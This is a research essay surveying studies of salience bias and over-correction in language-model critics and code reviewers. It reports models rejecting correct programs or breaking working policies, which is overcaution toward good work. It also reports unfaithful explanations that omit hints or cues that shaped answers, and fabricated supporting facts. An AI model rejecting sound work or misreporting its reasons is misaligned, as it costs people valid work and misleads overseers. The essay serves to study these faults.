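The case for salience bias relies on explanations that the critic wrote after the new numbers, so they can't have influenced the numbers. They may be accurate accounts of what did influence them, or justifications made up afterwards. The critic was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a separate text (its reasoning trace) before it replies, but the printed logs contain only the replies.

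The difference between trace and reply may be large for this family of models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints towards wrong answers. When a hint changed the answer, a keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the critic's family, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so short replies may account for part of the gap.

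Models that do have to justify their decisions also leave out some of what influenced them. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that models comparing two texts favoured one labelled as from 2025 over one labelled as from 1950. On one dataset, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points and Gemini's by 4. The models' justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a broader study of such cues, found that models rarely acknowledged them even when verdicts changed sharply. Similarly, the worst rollout could have driven some of the 71 harmful CartPole revisions whose explanations don't mention it.

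The opposite error, overcounting, matters more for the 76.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a cue while checking its answer even though the cue did not influence its reasoning. A word search counts that mention as influence. The worst rollout could therefore have caused more or less than 76.6% of the harmful revisions.

Asking for the explanation first would create another problem, because it can change the answer. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on housing choices with three models, it changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices, as well as the considerations the models mentioned. Reasoning also doesn't always produce the answer, even when it comes first. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes simple probes that could predict a model's final answer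 from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Pushing that activity towards a wrong answer changed the model's conclusion, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new one.

Models' explanations of their choices still have some value as evidence. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o made choices on behalf of imaginary people and then reported how heavily it had weighted each attribute of the options. Its reports correlated at 0.46 with the weights that researchers estimated from the choices, and training it to make such reports raised the correlation to 0.71. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a version in which researchers first trained models to use randomly chosen weights, so that the models could not guess them from common sense. The correlations were 0.54 and 0.50. Even there, the models may have been recalling a fact about themselves stored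 during training, rather than observing how they made each decision.

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps another model predict its decision on a similar case. Their measure is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

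For GPT-5.2, explanations raised predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 35% of the possible gain. Across 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations written for the same answers by models from other families. These achieved 28% to 33% of the possible gain, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that an outsider could supply by writing a sensible rationale for the answer. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly distinguishes producing a plausible rationale from identifying the source of a decision.

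In the first logged Pong episode, the edits probably did make the paddle move more, as the critic intended. This is decent evidence that the worst rollout shaped the edits, and it is stronger than a mention of that rollout alone. In the CartPole episode, the critic's main repair had no effect on the cart, so the critic's explanation is a much poorer guide to what shaped the edits.

### One rollout against three

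If showing the worst rollout causes harm, the three-rollout variant should do worse than the one-rollout variant. Its average gain per revision was lower on CartPole and Pong, but its share of harmful revisions was not clearly higher, and its average score was higher on six of the ten tasks.

The ceiling effect might explain part of the smaller gain on CartPole, where the three-rollout variant kept slightly better policies and had less room to improve them. It can't easily explain the smaller gain on Pong, which is the strongest published evidence against it. There, the three-rollout variant kept worse policies, averaging 1.83 points against 2.20, so it had more room to improve, but it gained only a quarter as much.

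The types of edit are mixed evidence. Abu Hara and colleagues counted how often the critic broke a nearly perfect policy and how often it made a small fix that suited the displayed behaviour but disrupted other runs.

| Share of all revisions | CartPole, one rollout | CartPole, three rollouts | Pong, one rollout | Pong, three rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a nearly perfect policy | 13.3% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
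| Small fix that backfired | 6.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.2% |

Small fixes backfired less often with three rollouts on both tasks, as intended. If the critic has a salience bias, it should also break more good policies with three rollouts, which happened on CartPole but not on Pong. The Pong figure may be low only because the three-rollout variant had fewer nearly perfect policies to break. A fair comparison would divide the number of broken policies by the number of nearly perfect ones, which Abu Hara and colleagues don't report.

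The two variants differ in more than the number of rollouts. The one-rollout critic received the scores and rollout records of earlier policies, while the three-rollout critic received only the scores. Seeing how earlier policies behaved may itself help a critic make better edits, so the missing records might explain the smaller gains with three rollouts. The two critics also revised different policies, because each system built on its own earlier results.

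Chance could also explain the gaps in overall scores, and not only on CartPole. The clearest gap is on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a slippery grid, where three rollouts scored higher by about 2.4 standard errors. One gap of that size among ten comparisons is not convincing. Abu Hara and colleagues ran significance tests comparing their full system with outside methods, but not comparing the two variants with each other.

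The results show that this critic damages good policies, and they make it likely that the worst rollout often influences its edits. They don't show that the critic would do less damage if it didn't see the worst rollout, or that the rollout influences the edits because it is vivid.

### A test that would settle it

We can find out whether a piece of evidence matters by changing it and seeing what the model does. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested small open models that chose between candidates from short profiles. A model might say it had ruled out a film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again. As controls, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the same profile, and tried both sentences on a candidate the model had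 not mentioned.

With three models and four candidates, the missing fact moved the choice more than the irrelevant sentence, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The effect was not statistically reliable with three other models, or with six candidates. The strongest result came from the six-candidate test, where an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than when he added it to the unmentioned candidate's. Without the controls, some of that effect would have looked like proof that the stated reason mattered. Rastogi also found that one rule for reading the models' choices had returned the option just rejected in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, which is a good reason to verify any automatic scan of model output.

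A similar test for the critic would start with a fixed set of policies, some nearly perfect and some poor, each with 20 recorded runs. The critic would review every policy under every condition, with the same history and the option to leave the policy unchanged. Since each policy would be compared with itself, the ceiling would affect all conditions equally.

The experiment would vary whether the third rollout shown is the worst run or another typical run of similar length, and whether the prompt states the number of failures and the lowest score. If sampling explains the results, showing the worst rollout should lead the critic to damage good policies only when the prompt omits the count. If salience explains them, this should still happen when the critic knows that 19 of 20 runs were perfect. If the critic is just clumsy or over-eager, it should do about the same damage in all four conditions.

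Showing the critic the worst rollout also gives it real information about what went wrong, so if showing it does harm, that would not prove vividness is to blame. To isolate vividness, researchers would need to give the critic the same facts about the same failure in two forms, such as a step-by-step record and a flat summary padded to equal length. They could also swap in a different failure, with the cart running off the track instead of the pole tipping over, and check whether the edited numbers change to match. That would show what drove the edit without relying on the critic's explanation.

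The experiment would need about 360 independent revisions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful revisions from 30% to 40%. That is about 1,440 revisions across four conditions, fewer than the 2,000 that Abu Hara and colleagues have already analysed. But repeated revisions of the same policy are not fully independent, so the actual number would depend on how many policies the set contains.

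## How models weigh striking, negative and summarised evidence

Until someone runs that test on a critic, the closest evidence comes from tasks that don't involve controllers. Researchers have measured how firmly language models hold an estimate, how much a string of rejections changes the next verdict, and how models respond to rare losses. Models give rare or negative items too much weight in some settings and almost ignore them in others, so the results don't show a general tendency to overweight striking evidence. The form of the evidence and the wording of the question can both make a large difference.

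### How many observations a belief is worth

A coin that has landed heads once in two tosses and one that has landed heads 20 times in 40 both have an estimated 50% chance of heads on the next toss. If that toss is heads, the first estimate should rise to 60% and the second only to 51%. For k heads in n tosses, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula that gives the failure rate of a policy. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "content" for what a belief predicts and "weight" for the number of new observations the belief is worth. Asking a model for its estimate reveals the content but not the weight.

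To measure the weight, they give a model some old tosses and then m new ones, and ask for the chance of heads. They repeat this with different shares of heads among the old and new tosses and fit a straight-line formula to the answers. The slope a is how much the estimate changes with the share of heads among the old tosses, and the slope S is how much it changes with the share among the new ones. The weight is

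w = m × a / S.

Suppose there are 64 old tosses and 16 new ones. When the share of heads among the old tosses goes from 25% to 75%, an ideal reader's estimate rises by 39 percentage points. The same change among the new tosses raises it by a quarter as much, so w is 16 × 4, or 64, the number of old tosses. If a model's estimate instead rose by 30 points for the old tosses and 20 for the new ones, w would be 16 × 30/20, or 24. The model would be treating the 64 old tosses as if there were only 24, so new evidence would change its estimate too much.

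Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a list of the outcomes in order or as a sentence stating the numbers of heads and tails. An ideal reader would learn the same thing from either. For the models, the list carried the weight of between 20 and 53 observations, and the summary between 9 and 151. The table shows results for four of the models on two questions that should get the same answer.

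| Model | Heads expected in 100 tosses: list | Heads expected in 100 tosses: summary | Chance of heads next: list | Chance of heads next: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models came no closer to 64. The three largest were off by a factor of 2.5 on average, and the other six by a factor of 2.1. The errors also had no consistent direction, so a developer can't correct them by multiplying by a constant.

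The researchers also used a more direct test that did not rely on slopes. For six of the models, they picked lists and summaries that had produced nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the summary-based estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the list-based one. In a fifth, the list-based estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary-based one. In the sixth, both moved by about the same amount.

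Errors of this size could matter a good deal to someone reviewing test runs. Suppose a model reads that a policy failed in about 5% of 64 runs, and then sees three more runs, one of them a failure. If it treats the summary as worth 64 observations, its estimate of the failure rate rises to about 6%. If it treats the summary as worth only 9 observations, the estimate rises to 12%, and at 151 it hardly changes. These figures leave out the small effect of the prior. The model that counts the summary as 9 observations would seem to give the new failure too much weight, but its actual error is giving the summary too little.

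The layout of the new evidence also mattered. When the 16 new tosses continued the line of old ones instead of starting a new line under their own heading, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss did not change, and Qwen3.8-27B's changed only slightly. A critic's prompt usually puts each displayed rollout under its own heading, which may give a failure more influence than it would have in a long list, though the experiment did not test rollouts. In the smaller models and two of the larger ones, stating the new tosses as a count moved the estimate about twice as far as writing them out. This suggests that individual cases do not always outweigh totals. But no toss is more vivid than another, so the experiment does not show what effect a dramatic failure would have.

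In all these tests the models answered without reasoning first. When three of them did reason first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67, whether the observations were listed or summarised. They used the written total even when they had miscounted. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of the list.

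The critic that damaged good controllers was also a reasoning model, so weighing evidence wrongly is probably only part of the problem. However, its prompt did not include a count of failures.

### Verdicts that follow a run of rejections

When a model reviews many items in one conversation, its earlier verdicts are still in its context as it judges the next item. Those verdicts concern other items and shouldn't affect the new one. In *AMEL* (short for "accumulated message effect on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) tested whether they do.

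The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit ran each combination ten times on 12 models from five providers, producing about 84,000 responses.

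In 15.3% of the combinations, the majority verdict differed from the one the model gave without any history. The figure was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of these flips would have happened anyway, because a model's answers vary a little between runs. But models answered very consistently when given an item by itself, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the flips. Items on which a model's answers varied without any history shifted about twice as much as items on which it always gave the same answer.

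Negative histories had the stronger effect. On the same items, the share of "no" or "yes" answers moved by an average of 17 percentage points after mostly negative verdicts and 11 points after mostly positive ones, a ratio of 1.52. These averages ignore direction. Temkit describes the overall shift as a move towards "no", but under the paper's own formula, the figures mean that every kind of history made "yes" more common.

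| Earlier verdicts | Change in the share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| 90% "no" | +11 points |
| Half "no", half "yes" | +10 points |
| 90% "yes" | +5 points |

Other data in the paper are consistent with the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected each of five harsh forum comments in all ten runs without a history, but accepted each in all ten runs after a mostly negative history. Temkit also measured the probability of "yes" directly for code reviews in two small models, and found that it rose after both negative and positive histories.

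If that reading is right, a string of rejections made the models more lenient. Perhaps a borderline piece of code looks better after several terrible ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because an evenly split history had almost the same effect, and the negative verdicts added only about one point to it. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that irrelevant history changes verdicts, and changes them more when it is negative than when it is positive, but poor evidence that negative material makes a model more negative.

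One follow-up result looks like salience bias, with a few negative items outweighing everything around them, but those items may have had no effect. Five mostly negative verdicts hidden among 45 evenly split ones shifted two models' code reviews as much as 50 mostly negative verdicts did, wherever in the conversation the five appeared. But 50 evenly split verdicts shifted the reviews just as much.

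Most of the effect depended on the earlier items being verdicts. When Temkit replaced them with trivia questions, such as the capital of France, the shift shrank by a factor of about four in GPT-4.1 Nano and 2.5 in Llama 3.2 3B.

### The car wash question

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "salience bias" for a different fault. In its main example, a user wants to get a car washed at a place 50 metres from home and asks whether to drive or walk. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to get there too.

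The benchmark has 1,145 questions of this type. Each one contains an impossible premise, along with numbers that make a calculation tempting. For example, a user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, fill a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it points out the impossibility and does not supply a plan that ignores it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8% of the questions, and eight models passed fewer than 30%. Models did worse on questions with more numbers.

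These rates are a poor guide to how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers tested candidate questions on a strong model, rewrote the ones it handled well, and kept those that exposed a failure.

In the car wash question, the salient detail (50 metres) is irrelevant to the answer, and the model has to supply the deciding fact from general knowledge. A critic's worst rollout is relevant evidence, but the critic needs to know how often such failures occur to judge how much weight to give it. A model could therefore do well on the car wash benchmark and still ruin good controllers by overreacting to a rare failure, or weigh frequencies carefully and still recommend walking to the car wash.

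With both faults, though, noticing a problem is not enough to prevent the error. GLM-5.1 identified the impossible premise but went along with it anyway in 44% of its responses, more often than it passed (27%). Wu and colleagues then took such responses from four models and asked again, either stating the problem openly or testing the relevant fact by itself. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. The models had the knowledge but did not apply it during the original task, much as the critic on Pong redesigned the policy despite having identified the failure as rare.

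### Rare events in a description and in experience

Psychologists have found that people treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them, an effect called the description–experience gap. People who read that a gamble has a 10% chance of a large loss tend to act as if the loss were more likely than that, while people who play the gamble repeatedly and see the results tend to act as if it were less likely.

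People who learn from experience seem to rely on small samples of past outcomes, which partly explains the gap. A loss with a 10% chance will be absent from any five rounds 59% of the time (0.9^5), so someone who judges by about five rounds will see no loss more often than not. A written description includes the loss however rare it is.

The display that the critic saw was selected to show the worst run, so, like a description, it includes the rare event that ordinary sampling tends to miss. But it omits the event's probability, which a proper description would include.

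Language models can underweight rare outcomes when choosing from experience, as people do, although apparently for another reason. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times, and showed them the payoffs of both options after each choice. In one task, the safe option always paid 0, while the risky one paid 1 point in 90% of rounds and lost 10 points in the other 10%. The risky option lost an average of 0.1 points per round, yet the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received its history. People chose it 71% of the time. In a mirror-image task, a rare gain of 10 points made the risky option better on average, but the models chose it only 14% to 49% of the time.

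On these totals, the models underweight rare events, but their round-by-round choices show that they over-reacted to a rare event just after it happened and then largely ignored it. In the round straight after a loss of 10, they almost always avoided the risky option, but one round later most of that reaction had gone, even when every prompt listed all the previous rounds. A simple rule of picking whichever option had just paid more would match 78% to 91% of the models' choices, compared with 67% of people's.

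So a model can underweight rare events over 100 rounds and still overweight one of them at a particular moment. This suggests that a failed rollout's position in the prompt could affect a critic, as well as its content. If the worst rollout distorts the review more at the end of the prompt than at the beginning, recency would explain the difference better than vividness.

Both were small models from 2024 that had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning. Stronger models behaved differently in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on standard gambling tasks and compared them with 120 people per task.

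In the task that required learning from experience, players drew cards from four decks. Two decks offered larger rewards but were worse over time because of occasional penalties. All five models scored higher than people. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices. The fit suggested that the language models relied more on the accumulated record than people did, which is close to the opposite of a recency bias. It also suggested that all the language models except GPT-4o reacted more strongly to penalties than people did.

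In another task, players saw ten boxes in two colours, knew how many there were of each, and bet on the colour of the box that held a coin. The fitted values implied that all five models treated likely events as even likelier and unlikely ones as even less likely, more so than people did. That would mean the models underweight rare events when the odds are stated, whereas people are known to overweight them. But the models nearly always bet on the more common colour, which is the best strategy, so some of the apparent distortion may reflect good play.

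If both results carried over to a critic, they would have opposite effects. A model that discounts small probabilities should give little weight to a failure in one run of 20, while a model that reacts strongly to losses should give it a lot. Neither task shows which effect would be stronger, because a player who draws a penalty can only choose a different card next time, whereas a critic has to explain the failure and propose a repair.

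For a language model, the equivalent of experience is usually a written history of outcomes. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) therefore compares choices made from stated odds with choices made from such histories, and calls any difference the description–history gap. Developers face a similar contrast when they decide whether to give a critic the failure rate or the records of the runs.

### Single cases against statistics

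In general tests of availability bias, language models look fairly resistant to striking examples. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on scenarios written with psychologists. In one, a user has recently heard about a plane crash and asks whether to fly. A biased answer advises against flying, while an unbiased one points out that crashes are very rare.

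On average, models avoided the biased answer in 72% of availability scenarios with the barest prompts and 87% with more detailed ones. The best model, o4-mini, averaged 98% across all prompt versions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, averaged 49%. The score counts every answer that is not biased as a success, including irrelevant ones, so it slightly overstates performance.

The same models did much worse on representativeness (judging by resemblance to a stereotype). They avoided the biased answer only 40% to 51% of the time, depending on the detail in the prompt. When asked which of two men was more likely to be a photographer, Gemma 2 9B chose the one with tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, although its answer included the caveat that clothes have no definite link to a profession.

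The good results on availability may be largely due to familiar examples. Texts about flying repeat the point about safety statistics so often that a model can give the right answer without weighing any evidence. No existing text gives the failure rate of a controller that a program has just generated, so the critic has to get that rate from the prompt, where a failed rollout also influences its judgment.

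A model that judges a frequency correctly may also still make a poor decision. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from four families classic psychology questions. The larger and newer models did better on questions about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro only two. On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, the larger and newer models were more likely to give the same irrational answers as people.

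In another of their experiments, models saw charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. The visual salience of the price path influenced GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro more than their smaller counterparts. If the same split between beliefs and choices holds for critics, a more capable critic might estimate a policy's failure rate correctly and still base its edits on the most eye-catching run. This is only a possibility, because the models tested are now old and a price chart is very different from a rollout record.

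### Reviews and other documents

Summaries of reviews usually show the opposite of salience bias. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which language models smooth over disagreement and give too much space to the majority view. A film that most critics liked and a few hated tends to get a summary in which everybody mildly liked it. In the paper's own data, critics directly contradicted one another on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting, for about 40% of films.

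In one set of experiments, some models, including GPT-5, could write reasonable summaries of conflicting reviews without help, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse with the same instructions. Results were more stable when a separate program first combined the opinions on each aspect and the language model only put the outcome into words.

A harsh review among favourable ones is much like a failed run among successes, but a model may play down the first and fixate on the second because the tasks differ. A summary is supposed to convey the general opinion, so a single dissenting review is easy to drop. A request for improvements makes the model look for faults, and it finds them in the harsh review. Coin tosses showed a milder version of this dependence on the task, since the same 64 tosses had very different weights under two questions with the same correct answer. Giving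 one model the same reviews and asking it for a summary, a score and a list of changes would test this explanation directly.

None of these experiments plants one extreme item among ordinary ones and varies only how striking it is. Nor does the benchmark in *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), although one of its categories has "salience" in its name. It measures that category mainly by asking a model to compare two answers and then swapping their order, which tests the effect of position, not vividness. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B. These large effects are another good reason to vary the position of the worst rollout in any test.

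A method for measuring the influence of single items already exists. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) has a model estimate the probability that a scientific hypothesis is true while reading up to 16 earlier findings. The influence of finding k is the change in the log-odds when the model reads it:

log(p_k / (1 − p_k)) − log(p_(k−1) / (1 − p_(k−1))),

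where p_k is the model's estimate after k findings. If a finding raises the estimate from 60% to 80%, the change is 1.39 − 0.41, or 0.98. (The paper calls this quantity the "weight of evidence". It measures how hard one item pushes, whereas the weight in the coin experiment measures how well a belief resists being pushed.)

This measure would also show whether a vivid account of a bad result changes a model's judgement more than a plain account of the same facts. It would work for product reviews and transcripts of customer calls as well as scientific findings.

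### Known and suspected causes

The best-supported cause of models misweighing evidence is the form in which it is presented. Li and colleagues changed the form while keeping the evidence the same, so the form must have caused the difference in how models weighed it. According to them, a model makes a new estimate from the text it attends to each time it answers, instead of keeping a running count. How strongly it believes something therefore depends on what it recovers from the text each time.

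Some of their other tests support this. In one, they blocked Llama-3.1-8B from looking back at the first 48 tosses in a list of 64 when it answered. The model had already processed the last 16 with the first 48 in view, so a stored count could have survived. The list's influence on its estimate fell to 34% of what it had been, and the weight fell to 29%.

They also altered the internal activity of several models to produce the estimate that a different list would have given. In the two smallest models, 16 new tosses removed most of this implanted estimate but much less of the influence of a real list. A neutral passage about a library left the implanted estimate in place. This fits the explanation, which predicts that an estimate with no text behind it is easy to overturn. But in Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual design, the implanted estimate lasted about as well as a real one, so the explanation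 may not cover every type of model.

Huang and colleagues also intervened in models' internal activity. They looked for patterns that distinguish prompts encouraging a mental shortcut from prompts warning against it, then pushed the activity of two open models away from the shortcut. This reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%, though it also lowered one model's performance on other tests by up to 19 percentage points. The intervention shows that these patterns influence biased answers, but not how the patterns arose.

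Explanations that trace the bias to training are mostly conjecture. Huang and colleagues suggest that models pick up the shortcuts that are common in human writing. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that predicting the next word teaches a model to favour recent text, because the last few sentences usually matter most in ordinary conversation. Both ideas are plausible, but neither group varied the training text to see whether the behaviour changed.

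The other common explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Bini and colleagues conjecture that it is one reason larger models make more human-like choices. To test whether safety training that rewards caution could explain the stronger effect of negative histories, Temkit reversed the code question so that "yes" meant rejecting the code. If the models were responding to the idea of rejection, the stronger effect should have switched from "no" histories to "yes" histories. It stayed with "no" in one model and almost disappeared in the other, but with only 21 items neither result was distinguishable from chance. Every kind of history also made approval more common, which is hard to explain by a bias towards caution.

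Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Itzhak and others, who found that training models to follow instructions amplified certain cognitive biases. Testing this for salience bias would mean giving the same rollouts to a model before and after such training and comparing how much a single failure changes its judgement.

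## Over-correction of work that was already good

Over-correction is changing or rejecting work that was already good, and so making the outcome worse. A critic can damage a good policy this way without seeing a vivid failure, even after reading the record of a flawless run.

### Needless edits to controllers

The simplest case is the variant in which the program always adopted the critic's revision, which lowered the score about a third of the time. Abu Hara and colleagues sorted these harmful revisions into four patterns:

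- Small fixes that backfire change one to three numbers. They suit the displayed rollout but disrupt behaviour in others.
- Needless revisions alter a policy that already scores close to the maximum.
- Full redesigns replace a policy that scores close to zero. Its runs are so short that their records contain little information, and the critic starts again from scratch.
- Chance covers cases in which the same revision scores differently from one set of runs to another.

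Needless revision was the most common pattern, accounting for about 40% of the harmful revisions on each task. It probably did more than 40% of the damage, because a nearly perfect policy's score can drop much further than one that is already close to zero.

Abu Hara and colleagues blame unrepresentative rollouts for most of the harm, but that explanation does not fit the needless revisions well. The critic in this variant saw the rollout whose score was closest to the average. If 19 of the 20 runs were perfect, that rollout was perfect too, so the critic probably saw no failure in many of these cases. The prompt required a revision, which explains why the critic changed something, but not why it changed enough to break a working policy.

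Seeing a rollout did not always help a variant that adopted every revision. Another variant drafted, criticised and revised a policy in a single call without seeing any rollouts. It averaged 418 steps on CartPole and 2.06 points on Pong, against 378 and 1.86 for the variant that saw a rollout and always adopted the revision. Abu Hara and colleagues chose these two tasks for close study because of that result, and on three of the other eight tasks the variant that saw a rollout did better.

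### Correct programs rejected as faulty

Models also over-correct when they review code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a short Python function and a description of what it should do, and asked whether the function met the description. They showed the models no test results, so no failed test could stand out. They used more than 700 exercises from three standard collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, each with a correct and a faulty program.

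Jin and Chen used three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for a short explanation. The third, the full prompt, asked for a yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table shows how often each model rejected correct programs.

| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | HumanEval: explanation | HumanEval: explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | MBPP: explanation | MBPP: explanation and fix |
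|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

The full prompt produced more false rejections than the bare question for every model, on QuixBugs as well as the two collections shown. Asking for an explanation alone more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval and MBPP but lowered Mistral's.

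Some of the extra strictness was useful. With the bare question, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty MBPP programs, and with the full prompt it accepted almost none. But it also rejected 451 correct programs, up from 184, which is about 14 more for each extra bug it caught. Half the programs in this test were faulty. If only one in ten were, GPT-4o would reject about 126 more correct programs for each extra bug it caught.

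The full prompt also made a rejection nearly worthless as evidence of a fault. With the bare question, GPT-4o rejected 96% of faulty MBPP programs and 36% of correct ones, so it was 2.7 times as likely to reject a faulty program as a correct one. With the full prompt, it rejected nearly all of the faulty programs and 88% of the correct ones. The ratio fell to about 1.1, which makes a rejection weaker evidence than a failure in the worst of 20 runs.

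The models gave their verdict before writing an explanation or fix, so writing these could not have changed the verdict, and the request itself must have shifted it. Two of the full prompt's three steps concern what to do about a fault, which may make a fault seem likely before the model has checked for one.

GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program and then explained why it worked. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check whether explanations matched verdicts, and found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own replies, 93% of which were of this kind. In 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, the model instead said "yes" and then alleged faults.

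Jin and Chen also classified the reasons that models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In about 48% of cases, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an example that would expose the error. In another 14%, it cited a requirement that was not in the description. It claimed mistakes at boundary values in 13% and misread the description in 12%. Models rarely complained about style or speed. Most false rejections therefore rested on false claims about the program or its task rather than on excessively high standards.

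Some of the rejections may be defensible, because a short description can have more than one reasonable reading and the "correct" program follows only one. But ambiguity can't explain why the rates changed with the prompt, since the programs and descriptions stayed the same. The age of the models is a bigger limitation, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may be less easily influenced by the prompt.

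### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Models can also damage their own good answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and others argued that without outside feedback, models often fail to improve their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Since then, developers have released reasoning models, which check their work before they answer, and researchers have trained models to correct themselves. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues cite two methods for this training. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning over several attempts at a problem, and ReVISE teaches a model when to stop revising.

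The 2023 result still holds for some capable models. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, then review its answers. Its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. It changed 21.65% of its answers, and 65.87% of the changed answers were wrong. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, some of which used debates among several copies of a model, between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong. Nilayam and colleagues conclude that the weak step is repair, because models detect errors but replace them with other errors.

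Their figures for GPT-4.1 point to a different problem. If 65.87% of the changed answers were wrong, the other 34.13%, or 7.4% of all answers, were right. These must have been wrong before the change, because each question has only one right answer. Accuracy still fell by two points, so about 9.4% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong.

| Change made by GPT-4.1 | Share of all answers |
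|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 7.4% |
| Right to wrong | 9.4% |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 4.9% |

Nilayam and colleagues state that fewer than 2% of the answers that models changed had been right. In this experiment the share must have been about 43%. Replies that the scoring program could not read might explain some of the drop in accuracy, but not enough to account for the difference. GPT-4.1 repaired about 60% of the wrong answers it changed, so it lost accuracy mainly because it changed too many right answers.

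GPT-4.1 could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, since it changed about 37% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones. But two-thirds of its answers were initially right, so changing right answers did more harm than changing wrong ones did good.

This holds more generally. Let a be the share of answers that are right at the start, s the share of wrong answers that the model successfully repairs, and f the share of right answers that it changes. Revision raises accuracy only if

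f < s(1 − a) / a.

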